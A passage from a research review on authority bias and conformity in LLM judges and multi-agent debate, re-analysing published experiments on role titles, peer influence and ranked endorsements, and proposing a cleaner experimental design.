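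Choi and colleagues then separated the items on which the titled agent took a side from those on which it declared a tie. The split changes the picture of the Expert on FairEval considerably. These are the numbers of questions on which General Public's verdict matched the Expert's, worked out from the published percentages:

| The Expert's verdict at turn 2 | Questions | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
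|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one answer | 61 | 52 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Tie | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 56 | 61 | 60 | 61 |

The net gain of five questions combines two opposite shifts. General Public came to agree with the Expert on all 61 questions where the Expert had taken a side, but preferred one of the answers every time the Expert had declared a tie.

The other titles follow the same pattern. On FairEval, General Public shared no ties with any of the nine titled agents at turn 4. On Topical-Chat, it shared between 0% and 10% of their ties, down from between 43% and 64% at the start. When the titled agent had taken a side, agreement at turn 4 was at least 93.3% on FairEval and 78.6% on Topical-Chat. The table gives the average change that Choi and colleagues report from turn 1 to turn 4 over both datasets, in percentage points.

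| Power type | Titled agent took a side | Titled agent declared a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | +28.7 | −36.0 |
| Referent | +32.3 | −32.6 |
| Expert | +35.9 | −31.1 |

With ties removed, GPT-4o looks much like DeepSeek R1. Choi and colleagues conclude that a titled agent influences General Public only when it takes a clear position, not when it calls a tie. They also find that removing ties makes the differences between power types more pronounced. Judge is the clearest example, since agreement with it did not rise on FairEval. They describe the changes for Foreman and Management as minimal too, but agreement with them rose by 13.3 and 12.3 points on FairEval, not far below the 14.8 to 17.9 points for the expert titles.

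"Unmoved" does not quite fit the tie group, though. On Topical-Chat, General Public called a tie at turn 1 on roughly half of these items, and by turn 4 it had changed nearly all of those verdicts. Something in the discussion changed them, even if it was not the titled agent's opinion at turn 2.

### The same conversation under a different name

The second experiment rules out the explanation that an agent called Expert writes better arguments. Choi and colleagues reused conversations between two agents called General Public, gave the second agent each of the nine titles in turn, and had both agents score the answers at the same turns as before. Because only the title changed, any difference between the conditions has to come from how the title affects the model's scoring.

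The original conversations, in which no judge has a title, serve as the control and are in the first row of this table. The table again shows the agreement rate at turn 1 and turn 4.

| Second agent's name | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General Public (control)** | **91.3 → 98.8** | **71.7 → 75.0** | **93.8 → 98.8** | **86.7 → 91.7** |
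| Judge | 53.8 → 62.5 | 63.3 → 61.7 | 87.5 → 98.8 | 85.0 → 96.7 |
| Foreman | 68.8 → 70.0 | 53.3 → 60.0 | 87.5 → 98.8 | 88.3 → 98.3 |
| Management | 61.3 → 68.8 | 55.0 → 48.3 | 86.3 → 96.3 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
| Supervisor | 65.0 → 68.8 | 46.7 → 58.3 | 86.3 → 97.5 | 88.3 → 98.3 |
| Leader | 70.0 → 75.0 | 48.3 → 66.7 | 81.3 → 100 | 86.7 → 96.7 |
| Mentor | 73.8 → 76.3 | 53.3 → 71.7 | 81.3 → 97.5 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
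| Specialist | 61.3 → 65.0 | 55.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 97.5 | 85.0 → 96.7 |
| Expert | 65.0 → 70.0 | 56.7 → 51.7 | 85.0 → 98.8 | 86.7 → 95.0 |
| Attorney | 66.3 → 77.5 | 46.7 → 73.3 | 82.5 → 98.8 | 91.7 → 98.3 |

GPT-4o's figures for Management above differ from those in the January preprint, which appear to be misprints. The preprint gives rates such as 48.3% for FairEval, which are impossible with 80 questions, and its Topical-Chat figures for Management repeat the Leader's from FairEval. The figures above come from adding up the preprint's separate results for ties and other verdicts. Those results also contain an error, because they show General Public sharing 96.8% of the Judge's ties on FairEval at turn 1 and 32.2% at turn 4, while the Judge's overall rates are consistent only with 9.7% and 3.2%.

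Agreement also rises in the control, where neither agent has a title, by 3.3 to 7.5 points from turn 1 to turn 4. But Choi and colleagues focus more on the starting rates. For GPT-4o on FairEval, the agents agreed on 91.3% of questions at turn 1 when neither had a title, compared with 53.8% to 73.8% when the second agent had one. Titles also lowered the starting rate in GPT-4o's Topical-Chat results and DeepSeek R1's FairEval results. Choi and colleagues describe this drop as consistent, but it is missing from DeepSeek R1's Topical-Chat results, where the control began at 86.7% and the titled pairs at 85.0% to 91.7%.

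With GPT-4o on FairEval, the gap persisted. The untitled control pair reached 98.8% at turn 4, while no titled pair exceeded 77.5%. Agents with a titled colleague ended up further from that colleague's turn-2 verdict than the control agents did, which is not what one would expect from authority bias. With DeepSeek R1, the titled pairs ended up about level with the control on FairEval and a little above it on Topical-Chat.

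Agreement with GPT-4o's titled agent again depended on whether that agent had declared a tie. When it had taken a side, agreement rose from 81.6–91.7% at turn 1 to at least 94.8% at turn 4 on FairEval, and from 40.0–62.2% to at least 85.0% on Topical-Chat. When it had declared a tie, agreement fell almost to zero by turn 4 on both datasets. Choi and colleagues did not publish the same split for the untitled control, so we can't check directly whether an agent without a title would have declared as many ties after reading the same messages.

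They report the same ranking of the types of power as in the free discussions, with legitimate titles weakest, and point out that DeepSeek R1's agreement with the expert titles stayed at 95% or more from turn 4 onwards. The results only partly support this ranking. Legitimate titles clearly have the smallest average rise in DeepSeek R1's FairEval results and GPT-4o's Topical-Chat results, but not in the other two columns once the Management figures are corrected. Titles of the same type can also have very different effects. Attorney and Expert are both supposed to represent expert power, but with GPT-4o on Topical-Chat, agreement with the Attorney rose by 26.6 points while agreement with the Expert fell by 5.

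### Firm titles and flexible colleagues

Choi and colleagues explain the low starting rates by the titled agent's own verdicts rather than by its colleague's deference. General Public gives its turn-1 verdict before its colleague has spoken, and in the second experiment it does so after the same opening message whatever the colleague's name is, so its verdict should be the same in every condition. If agreement at turn 1 is lower with a titled colleague, the difference must come mostly from the titled agent's verdict at turn 2. A titled second agent departs from the first agent's verdict more often than an untitled one, which usually gives the same verdict.

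Choi and colleagues infer that authority bias arises because agents with titles are less inclined to conform and General Public is too ready to agree with others. When neither agent has a title, the opening message shapes both verdicts, which stay close to the first speaker's initial position. When the second agent has a title, it departs from that position at turn 2, and General Public gradually comes to agree with it. They think this pattern settles early and then persists, which would explain why the rates level off after turn 4. Because the messages in the second experiment never change, they attribute the pattern to the role names and conclude that models recognise the social rank those names imply.

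On this account, much of the effect is not strictly deference, because a flexible agent might move just as far towards an untitled agent that disagreed with it. Choi and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this, since they also write that GPT-4o's General Public follows the titled agent's opinion whenever that agent takes a side.

The evidence that the titled agent holds its position is weaker than the evidence that its turn-2 verdict differs. The study reports the agent's verdict only at turn 2, so it can't show whether the agent kept its position until turn 12. In the second experiment, the agent did not write the messages in which it supposedly stands its ground. GPT-4o's Expert differed from General Public's first verdict on 28 of the 80 FairEval questions in that experiment, but on 19 of those it had declared the two answers equal. Those ties might reflect independence, but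 they could just as well reflect indecision.

Choi and colleagues recommend that people who build panels pay attention to this asymmetry. Making ordinary agents more sceptical of titles would address only half of the problem they describe, because the titled agent would still be harder to persuade than its colleagues. The paper does not test any remedy.

They acknowledge two limitations. They have results for only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, because they needed models that could converse fluently for 12 turns. They also tested titles only in evaluation, and authority may have different effects in the other work developers use multi-agent systems for, such as creative work, technical problem-solving and strategic planning. In an engineering team of agents, for instance, a foreman's title might have more influence than it does in a debate about which of two chat replies is better.

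## Is that deference, or do judges converge anyway?

Two copies of the same model that read the same messages may come to agree whatever their names are. Choi and colleagues count any rise in agreement after turn 1 as authority bias, so their measure would include this convergence too. Their second experiment makes it possible to check this because it scores the same conversations with and without a title on the second agent. They report only percentages, so the question counts that follow are recalculations.

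### How much disagreement do untitled judges settle?

One way to compare the conditions is to count the questions on which General Public's first verdict differed from its colleague's turn-2 verdict, and see how far that count had fallen by turn 4. This measures the net change, since a new disagreement on one question offsets a resolved disagreement on another.

| Model and dataset | Second agent's name | Disagreements at turn 1 | Disagreements at turn 4 | Settled (net) |
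|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | General Public | 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | Judge | 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | General Public | 8 | 5 | 3 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | Judge | 9 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-4o, FairEval | General Public | 7 | 1 | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-4o, FairEval | Expert | 28 | 24 | 4 of 28 |
| GPT-4o, FairEval | Expert, leaving out its ties | 9 | 0 | 9 of 9 |

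On FairEval, the untitled DeepSeek R1 pair settled 80% of its disagreements and the pair with a Judge settled 90%. Settling one more disagreement would have taken the untitled pair to 100%, so the difference is no evidence that the title mattered.

DeepSeek R1's results on Topical-Chat are the strongest evidence for an effect. The untitled pair settled three of its eight disagreements, while the pairs with one of the nine titles settled between 63% and 86% of theirs. But all nine are compared with the same eight disagreements, and if the untitled pair had settled two more, it would have matched the Expert's five of eight. For the Judge alone, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 15% that a difference at least this large would arise by chance, and even that test treats the disagreements as independent and ignores that the counts are net.

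Judges also vary from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates across repeated trials at temperature zero of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of small variations in how the provider's servers run the model. *Jagged Judges* (2026) puts the rate for frontier judges at 2% to 9%, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same verdict more than 95% of the time. At rates of 3% to 8%, between two and five verdicts out of 60 would change even with the same input. DeepSeek R1's titled pairs finished two to four questions above the control on Topical-Chat, and Choi and colleagues report no repeat runs.

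GPT-4o's General Public may have come to agree with an untitled colleague about as readily as with a titled one. Leaving out ties declared by the titled agent, the pairs with the nine titles together settled 61 of 67 disagreements, or 91%, against 86% for the untitled pair. The comparison is inexact because the untitled pair's figures still include any ties its second agent declared. The pair with an Expert settled only 4 of 28 disagreements with the Expert's ties included, but all nine that remained without them, so the title does not seem to have prevented convergence.

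### Titles brought more ties

Ties account for most of the extra disagreement at turn 1. Across the nine titles, GPT-4o's two agents initially disagreed in 252 cases on FairEval, and the titled agent had called a tie in 185 of them.

Choi and colleagues do not report how many ties the untitled second agent declared, but the maximum can be worked out from General Public's opening verdicts, which should be the same in every condition. When the second agent was a Mentor, both agents declared a tie on four questions, and on another five the Mentor chose a side that General Public did not. General Public therefore declared at most nine ties. The untitled agent disagreed with General Public on only seven questions, so it can have declared at most 9 + 7 = 16 ties, fewer than any of the titled agents, which declared between 18 (Attorney) and 31 (Judge).

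Changing the name therefore probably made GPT-4o more willing to call two answers equal. This affected the agent that holds the title, which is an unusual kind of authority. The effect was also unstable, since "Judge" had the fewest ties of any title in the free discussions (9 of 80) and the most when the conversation was fixed.

General Public moved the other way. By turn 4 it matched all 56 of the Expert's firm verdicts and none of the Expert's 24 ties, so it no longer declared a tie on any of the 80 questions. At turn 1 it had declared at least five. A judge that stops declaring ties will agree more often with another judge's firm verdicts, and less often with its ties, even if the other judge has no influence on it. This may explain some of the effect that Choi and colleagues attribute to the power of a clear position.

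Ties can't explain all of General Public's changes. It declared at most nine ties at the start and shared five of them with the Expert, so at most four of the nine disagreements over the Expert's firm verdicts involved a tie. On the other five or more, General Public first preferred one answer and later the other. But it was reading the same arguments as in the control, where the agents settled six of seven disagreements with no titles shown.

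### Two agents with the same name

The untitled control calls both agents General Public, a flaw that may matter more than the small counts. The second agent's prompt gives it that name, and the conversation it reads opens with a message under the same name, so it may well treat that message as its own and stick to it.

If so, the control's unusually high agreement at turn 1 (73 of 80 questions for GPT-4o on FairEval, against 43 to 59 with a title) is little evidence about the effect of rank. When Choi and colleagues renamed the second agent "Expert", they gave it both a title and a name different from its colleague's, so their data can't separate the two effects. The name "Reader" would also have distinguished the agent, without giving it a title. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) tests a remedy for a related problem. It removes the cues that identify who wrote each message, because they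 can lead an agent to defer to others or be overconfident in its own view.

The other half of the explanation is that titled agents hold their position, but the paper never measures this. In the second experiment, where the messages are fixed, the titled agent could have reversed every verdict at turn 4 without changing any published figure. One could test the claim by comparing the titled agent's verdicts at turns 4, 8 and 12 with its verdict at turn 2, and doing the same for an untitled second agent.

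### Do expert titles have more pull than official ones?

Choi and colleagues also conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones. The next table shows the average percentage-point rise in agreement from turn 1 to turn 4 in the free discussions, recalculated from their published rates.

| Power type | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
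|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

The ordering holds for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek R1 it disappears on FairEval and reverses on Topical-Chat.

The reversal is not good evidence for legitimate titles, though, because agreement with expert titles had little room to rise. DeepSeek R1's agents initially agreed on 90% to 93% of the Topical-Chat items with expert titles, and they reached 100% with all three. Expert titles rank last by the rise in agreement but first by the share of initial disagreements that the agents settled, which was 15 of 15 with expert titles, 17 of 20 with referent titles and 19 of 22 with legitimate titles.

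GPT-4o's gap on FairEval is harder to dismiss. Out of 240 verdicts per group, the net gain was 4 for legitimate titles, 20 for referent titles and 19 for expert titles. Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the three titles in each group share the same 80 questions, so the effective sample is smaller than 240. Each type of power is also represented by only three titles, which is very few if the results for individual titles are as erratic as those for "Judge".

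Errors in the tables add some doubt. The January preprint misprints the GPT-4o figures for Management in the second experiment, which changes how the three types of title rank. With the misprinted figures, legitimate titles average a rise of about 1 point on FairEval, the smallest of the three. With the corrected figures, they average 5.8 points, more than the referent titles (3.8) and close to the expert ones (6.7).

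Two more results from the free discussions seem inconsistent. In the overall results, GPT-4o's General Public agrees with the Foreman on 53 FairEval questions at turn 1, but the separate results for ties and firm verdicts add up to 55. DeepSeek R1's rates for Management on FairEval, 78.1% and 90.6%, are impossible with 80 questions but would fit 50 and 58 out of 64, so perhaps some questions are missing. Both problems are fairly small, but they could matter because the differences between the groups are also fairly small.

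### Changing an answer with nobody to defer to

Choi and colleagues never asked General Public to judge again without a colleague's message, so they can't show how often it would have changed its verdict on its own. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes that condition. Five GPT-4o agents at temperature zero answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark without seeing one another's answers. For 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, each agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer.

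In the first run, the agent reconsidered its answer without seeing anything from its peers. In the second, it saw its peers' stances (the options they had chosen), and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. No agent had a title. The table shows how often agents changed their answer, including on a second test, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| What the agent saw | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
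|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| Peers' stances | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Peers' stances and reasoning | 50.6% | 51.1% |

On MMLU-Pro, peers added less than 14 points to the share of answers that changed without them. A study with only the last condition might have concluded that discussion changed half of the answers.

Hao and colleagues nevertheless found that peers did influence agents' answers. Of the 5,200 combinations of agent and question, 3,277 kept the same answer in the run without peers. In 960 of these, or 29.3%, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw the peers' stances (95% interval 27.5% to 31.2%). In another 487, it resisted the stances but adopted a peer's answer once it saw the reasoning. An agent can thus adopt the answer of a peer that has no title and gives no reasons, so an experiment on titles must subtract the switching that occurs without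 them.

Hao and colleagues call the 29.3% strict conformity, but the figure depends on a single solo run. An agent that kept its answer in that run might change it in another. If it did so by chance in the run with stances, and its new answer matched a peer's, it would count as conforming. A second solo run on the 3,277 stable cases would show how much of the 29.3% is this kind of noise. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one run, although their concern is that it may miss some conformity.

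The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. Across all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider, with nothing else different. ChatEval tells every agent to confer with the other referees and think critically, which could push a judge to revise before it has seen a good argument.

Models also differ widely in how often they change an answer without seeing their peers' stances. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 11.9% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' stances, perhaps because they gave it an answer to settle on. It still conformed by the stricter measure, at a rate of about 39%, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (both calculated from the published counts).

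The number of peers who agreed with an agent had a strong effect even without ranks. GPT-4o agents that were right at first, and stayed right when they reconsidered alone, switched to a peer's wrong answer in 68.4% of cases when none of the other four agents agreed with them, but in only 6.3% when three did. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found a similar pattern in teams solving logic puzzles. Agents that began a round sharing a wrong answer with the majority seldom gave it up. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, did so in only 3.6%. Some of that gap must come from the weaker model being worse at the puzzles.

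Hao and colleagues also tested a single peer, a setup closer to a two-agent ChatEval panel. They used 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of being easy to mislead. They told the model that its earlier answer had been correct, then showed it a peer with a fixed wrong answer. The peer either gave only its answer, said that the answer was correct, added text that did not help solve the problem, or argued for the answer with plausible but wrong reasoning.

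| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer and empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer and plausible reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Because of how the researchers chose the cases, these rates don't measure how often a model gives way in ordinary discussion. In nearly half the cases, the earlier answer shown to GPT-4o was not the one it had actually given. The differences down each column are more useful. Plausible reasoning worked best on all three models. Empty reasoning helped with GPT-4o but backfired with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So an agent called "Expert" that writes longer messages could gain influence over GPT-4o through length alone. The longer messages contained both more text and more argument,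 so this test can't show which of the two mattered.

### Agreeing without changing one's answer

Unlike exam questions, most of the open comparisons in FairEval have no right answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used 50 opinion questions from cross-national surveys, which are closer to a judge's task in this respect. The debaters were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, plus Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They debated in groups of two or three. At each turn, a debater replied to a message, reported how far it agreed with that message, and gave its current answer to the original question.

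Without instructions about tone, the debaters reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies, depending on the group. Instructions to be hostile cut this to between 10% and 19%. The debaters' choices hardly changed. In the two-member debates, they switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and over a whole debate kept their first choice in more than 92% of comparisons. Some of the strong agreement was between members that had held the same view from the start. A panel judge's friendly tone is therefore poor evidence that it has deferred.

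Most switches followed an open concession. When a debater strongly agreed with a peer that had just pushed back against it, it switched options every time in the groups of only GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed group. Each of these figures covers only 16 to 20 turns. Qian also secretly instructed one debater to oppose the message it was answering. Its partner then switched in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Each condition had 300 cases.

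To separate the effect of an argument from that of extra text, Qian replaced the peer's message with neutral filler of about the same length and had the two open models rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the real argument, while Inkling's was 6.97 and 6.84. The arguments weakened Qwen's support for what it had written, but rarely enough to change its choice. No condition showed a peer's stance without its reasons, so this study, unlike Hao and colleagues', can't separate the effect of the stance from that of the reasons.

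Qian's models changed their answers in about 5% of turns, while GPT-4o, in the study by Hao and colleagues, did so in 37% of cases with no peers. The gap may arise because Qian's models are newer and because Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents had disagreed, where answers were presumably less secure. The way the studies asked for answers may also matter, since Qian's debaters gave their choice along with a reply to a peer and were not asked to reconsider.

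Models seem to favour an answer much more strongly when they can see that they gave it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% when the conversation included its own answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. This makes the problem with ChatEval's untitled control more serious. If a model favours an answer that it recognises as its own, a second agent called General Public could easily favour a message signed "General Public".

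### A test that would isolate deference

A decisive experiment could take most of its design from these studies. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Qian gave any agent a rank, and Choi and colleagues had no solo condition and no neutral name that differed from General Public.

The judge under test would first compare two answers alone. The researchers would record its verdict, show it one message from a colleague, and ask it to judge again, using the same neutral request in every condition. The solo baseline must use the same model as the panel, because several comparisons in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) changed sign when the baseline model changed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also gives the solo agent the same amount of computation as the agent that reads a peer's message.

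Across four conditions, the colleague would send no message, filler, a bare stance, or a stance with reasons. The researchers would write or select the text in advance and use the same text for every name. They would assign the stance at random, so it carried no information about which answer was better. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) already does this with scores. Its judge grades a fixed answer, either with no earlier score or with a random one that the prompt presents as a real evaluation. Random assignment would also deal with ties, because the researchers would decide in advance how often the colleague declares one.

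Each message would appear under "Expert" and under several neutral names, such as "Reader" or "Participant B", none of them the judge's own. The neutral names would show how much verdicts vary when names carry no rank, and the effect of "Expert" would have to be larger than that variation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly separated labels from the models behind them by giving agents false information about their peers' model families. The groups that formed followed the announced families more closely than the true ones.

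If "adopts" means that the judge's second verdict is the colleague's assigned one, and the analysis covers cases where its first verdict was different, then

peer influence = P(adopts | stance, neutral name) − P(adopts | no message),

deference = P(adopts | stance, title) − P(adopts | stance, neutral name).

In the condition with no message, "adopts" means only that the judge happens to move to the verdict the colleague would have favoured. Hao and colleagues measured something close to the first quantity. Answering the question about titles requires the second, and repeating that measurement with reasons attached would show whether a good argument makes the title irrelevant. Showing the judge filler text under the name "Expert" would reveal any effect of the title alone, such as a general change in the number of ties.

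To study how a title affects its holder, the researchers would swap the roles, giving the title to the judge under test and a neutral name to its colleague. They would record the judge's verdict after each of several opposing messages. If titles make judges less responsive to disagreement, a judge called "Expert" should keep its first verdict longer than one called "Reader" that began with the same verdict and read the same messages.

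All of this needs far more than 80 questions. Suppose 30% of judges adopt an untitled colleague's stance. With 80 cases in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a title effect would have to be around 20 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same reliability takes roughly 1,400 cases per condition, or fewer if the analysis pairs verdicts on the same question. Repeating each call several times would show how many verdicts change even with an identical prompt.

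## Does a higher rank pull a model further towards a wrong answer?

The questions in the panel experiments seldom have a right answer, so a changed verdict there can't count as a mistake. Exam questions do have right answers, so they can show whether an endorsement misleads a model, as when it picks the right option by itself but a wrong one after reading that a physician prefers it. The models in this section answer questions or hold conversations rather than judge others' work, so the results bear on LLM judges only indirectly. But these studies compare several ranks, which most studies of expert labels on answers did not.

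### One line, four ranks

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave multiple-choice questions to 11 open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The questions came from AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems), LEXam (law exams), and MedMCQA and MedQA (medical exams). Each question had nine versions. One had no endorsement, four ended with a line endorsing the right option, and four with a line endorsing a wrong one. A typical line reads "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B."

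Each field has four endorsers of increasing rank. In algebra they are a high-school student, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor. In medicine they are a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. In law they are an undergraduate, a third-year law student, a law clerk and a senior legal counsel. The endorsement gives no reasons, and only the description of the endorser changes between ranks. Every endorser has a rank, so the study can compare ranks but can't show the effect of an endorsement from someone described only as "a person".

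Like Ye and colleagues, Mammen and colleagues report a robustness rate, here the share of answers that an endorsement leaves unchanged. They add two other measures:

change in accuracy = accuracy with endorsement − accuracy without,

change in entropy = H with endorsement − H without, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives option i. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over the options and low when it is confident in one. With natural logarithms, four equally likely options give an entropy of 1.39, while 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three gives 0.17. A fall in entropy therefore means the model has become more confident, whether or not its answer is right.

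The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models' output for the option letters. The models wrote no text before answering, and the same prompt always gives the same result.

### A physician against a first-year student

The clearest example in the paper is DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on MedQA. This small model was trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, the much larger model used in the panel experiments. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of the questions correctly. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

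| Endorser | Right option: accuracy | Right option: same answer | Wrong option: accuracy | Wrong option: same answer | Wrong option: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 | 73.4% | −1.9 | 80.0% | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | 77.8% | −3.3 | 79.7% | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | 80.4% | −9.3 | 75.8% | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | 61.4% | −35.6 | 38.6% | −0.261 |

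A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 points, while the same endorsement from a physician lowered it by 35.6 points, to 18.7%. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy to 92.4%. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident on average. Since about 81% of its answers in that condition were wrong, most of this extra confidence was probably misplaced.

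The robustness rate is harder to interpret. The physician's endorsement of the right answer changed 38.6% of the answers, and almost all of those changes must have been from wrong to right, because accuracy rose by nearly the same amount. The first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer changed 20% of the answers but had hardly any net effect on accuracy. There was no sampling noise, so these changes probably reflect how easily any added line can change the model's answer.

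Mammen and colleagues write that the gain from a right endorsement starts "near zero" with the first-year student, but the top row of their table shows a loss of 12.7 points. The student's endorsement hurt performance more when it was right than when it was wrong. The model seems to have avoided the option the student chose.

### Measuring the pull of an endorsement

The loss after a right endorsement suggests that comparing everything with the baseline mixes two things: the direction in which the endorser points, and the disturbance caused by adding a line at all. Subtracting the accuracy after a wrong endorsement from the accuracy after a right one, for the same endorser, removes most of the second. A model that always adopts the endorsed option would score 100 points on this difference, a model that ignores endorsements would score 0, and a negative value means that the model moves away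 from the endorsed option. Calculated from the published MedQA results, the differences for four of the models are:

| Model | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | −10.8 | −1.6 | +20.9 | +73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +8.9 | +27.3 | +39.1 | +91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.7 | −3.8 | −0.5 | +67.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +23.9 | +30.4 | +49.4 | +76.0 |

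The values in all four rows rise from left to right, which is good evidence that rank matters to these models on medical questions. The evidence from the panel experiments is much weaker, since results for different titles differed by a few questions out of 80.

Mammen and colleagues go further and describe the shifts as proportional to expertise, which is doubtful. A chief resident is a qualified doctor near the end of specialist training, and probably knows far more than a third-year student and only somewhat less than a board-certified physician. Yet the largest step in every row is the last one, ranging from 27 points for Olmo to 68 for Llama. Llama 3.1 8B's answers barely shifted for anyone except the physician. Perhaps the phrase "board-certified" has a strong effect because it often appears near reliable medical statements in the models' training data. Testing several phrases for the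 same rank would show how much the wording matters.

Following the physician can be reasonable. A model that gets 54% of the questions right, and has reason to think a physician would get 90%, should usually take the physician's answer. In this experiment half of the physician's endorsements were wrong, but the prompt didn't include that information. Stating how often a source has been right would make this a different test. Deferring would be harder to defend on questions where the model had been almost certain of the right answer, but the published averages don't separate those questions from the rest.

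### Models that break the pattern

Some models became more accurate after a wrong endorsement. Qwen 2.5 14B improved at algebra after every wrong endorsement, by 18.5 points when it came from a high-school student and by 11.4 when it came from a professor. Phi-4 gained between 3.5 and 14.2 points in the same conditions. On MedQA, Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 25.7% to 47.7% after a first-year student endorsed a wrong option.

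A false hint can't add medical knowledge to a model. More likely, the plain version of the question understated how well these models could answer, perhaps because they were not ready to start their output with an answer letter, and the extra line happened to help. If so, the change from the baseline is a poor measure of influence for these models. The difference between right and wrong endorsements doesn't depend on the baseline, and by that measure Qwen3-4B-Thinking shows the same pattern as the other models.

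Llama 3.1 8B is an exception in algebra. Its accuracy after a professor's endorsement was 25.1% whether the professor was right or wrong, and it also made no difference whether the undergraduate or the graduate student was right. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, by contrast, followed nearly everybody. When a high-school student endorsed the right answer, its accuracy in algebra rose from 27.6% to 83.5%. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong endorsements was 77 points for the high-school student and 82 for the professor. The same model had moved away from the choices of a first-year medical student.

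In law, Gemma 3 12B lost 25.4 points when a third-year student endorsed a wrong answer and 21.5 when a law clerk did. This mild reversal may reflect the ranking, which the researchers drew up themselves, more than the model, since it isn't obvious that a clerk outranks a student who is about to qualify. The senior legal counsel clearly had the largest effect, a loss of 39.7 points.

### Are reasoning models any safer?

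Four of the 11 are reasoning models, and Mammen and colleagues conclude that they are about as susceptible as the others. The fairest comparison is between two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, one with reasoning training and one without, and their scores fell by nearly the same amount. When a professor endorsed a wrong answer in algebra, the reasoning version's score fell 16.9 points and the other's fell 16.5. When a physician did so on MedMCQA, they fell 27.7 and 26.3 points.

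However, none of these models reasoned during the test, because the researchers took each answer from the model's first output probabilities. The result shows that training a model to reason doesn't protect the answers it gives without reasoning first. People normally let such models reason before answering, and the result provides little evidence about whether that would protect the answer. The mixed results of Wang and colleagues are more relevant to that question, because their reasoning models did reason before answering.

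The missing reasoning also explains a lot about the algebra results. AQuA-RAT questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%, and the 11 models scored between 18% and 36% without an endorsement. Most word problems take several steps, so a model that must answer at once has little to go on. If it is guessing, it has no worked-out answer to abandon, and it is reasonable for it to take a hint from anyone. This helps explain why mathematics had the lowest robustness rates, which Mammen and colleagues find interesting because it is the most objective of the fields. The low baselines also limit how much accuracy a model can lose. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B started at 27.6% in algebra and lost 20.9 points with the high-school student's endorsement, which left little room for a larger drop with the professor's.

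MedQA is the better dataset for testing the effect of rank, at least for models whose baseline accuracy is well above 25%. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered enough MedQA questions correctly at baseline for its accuracy to have room to fall.

### Subtracting an "expert" direction

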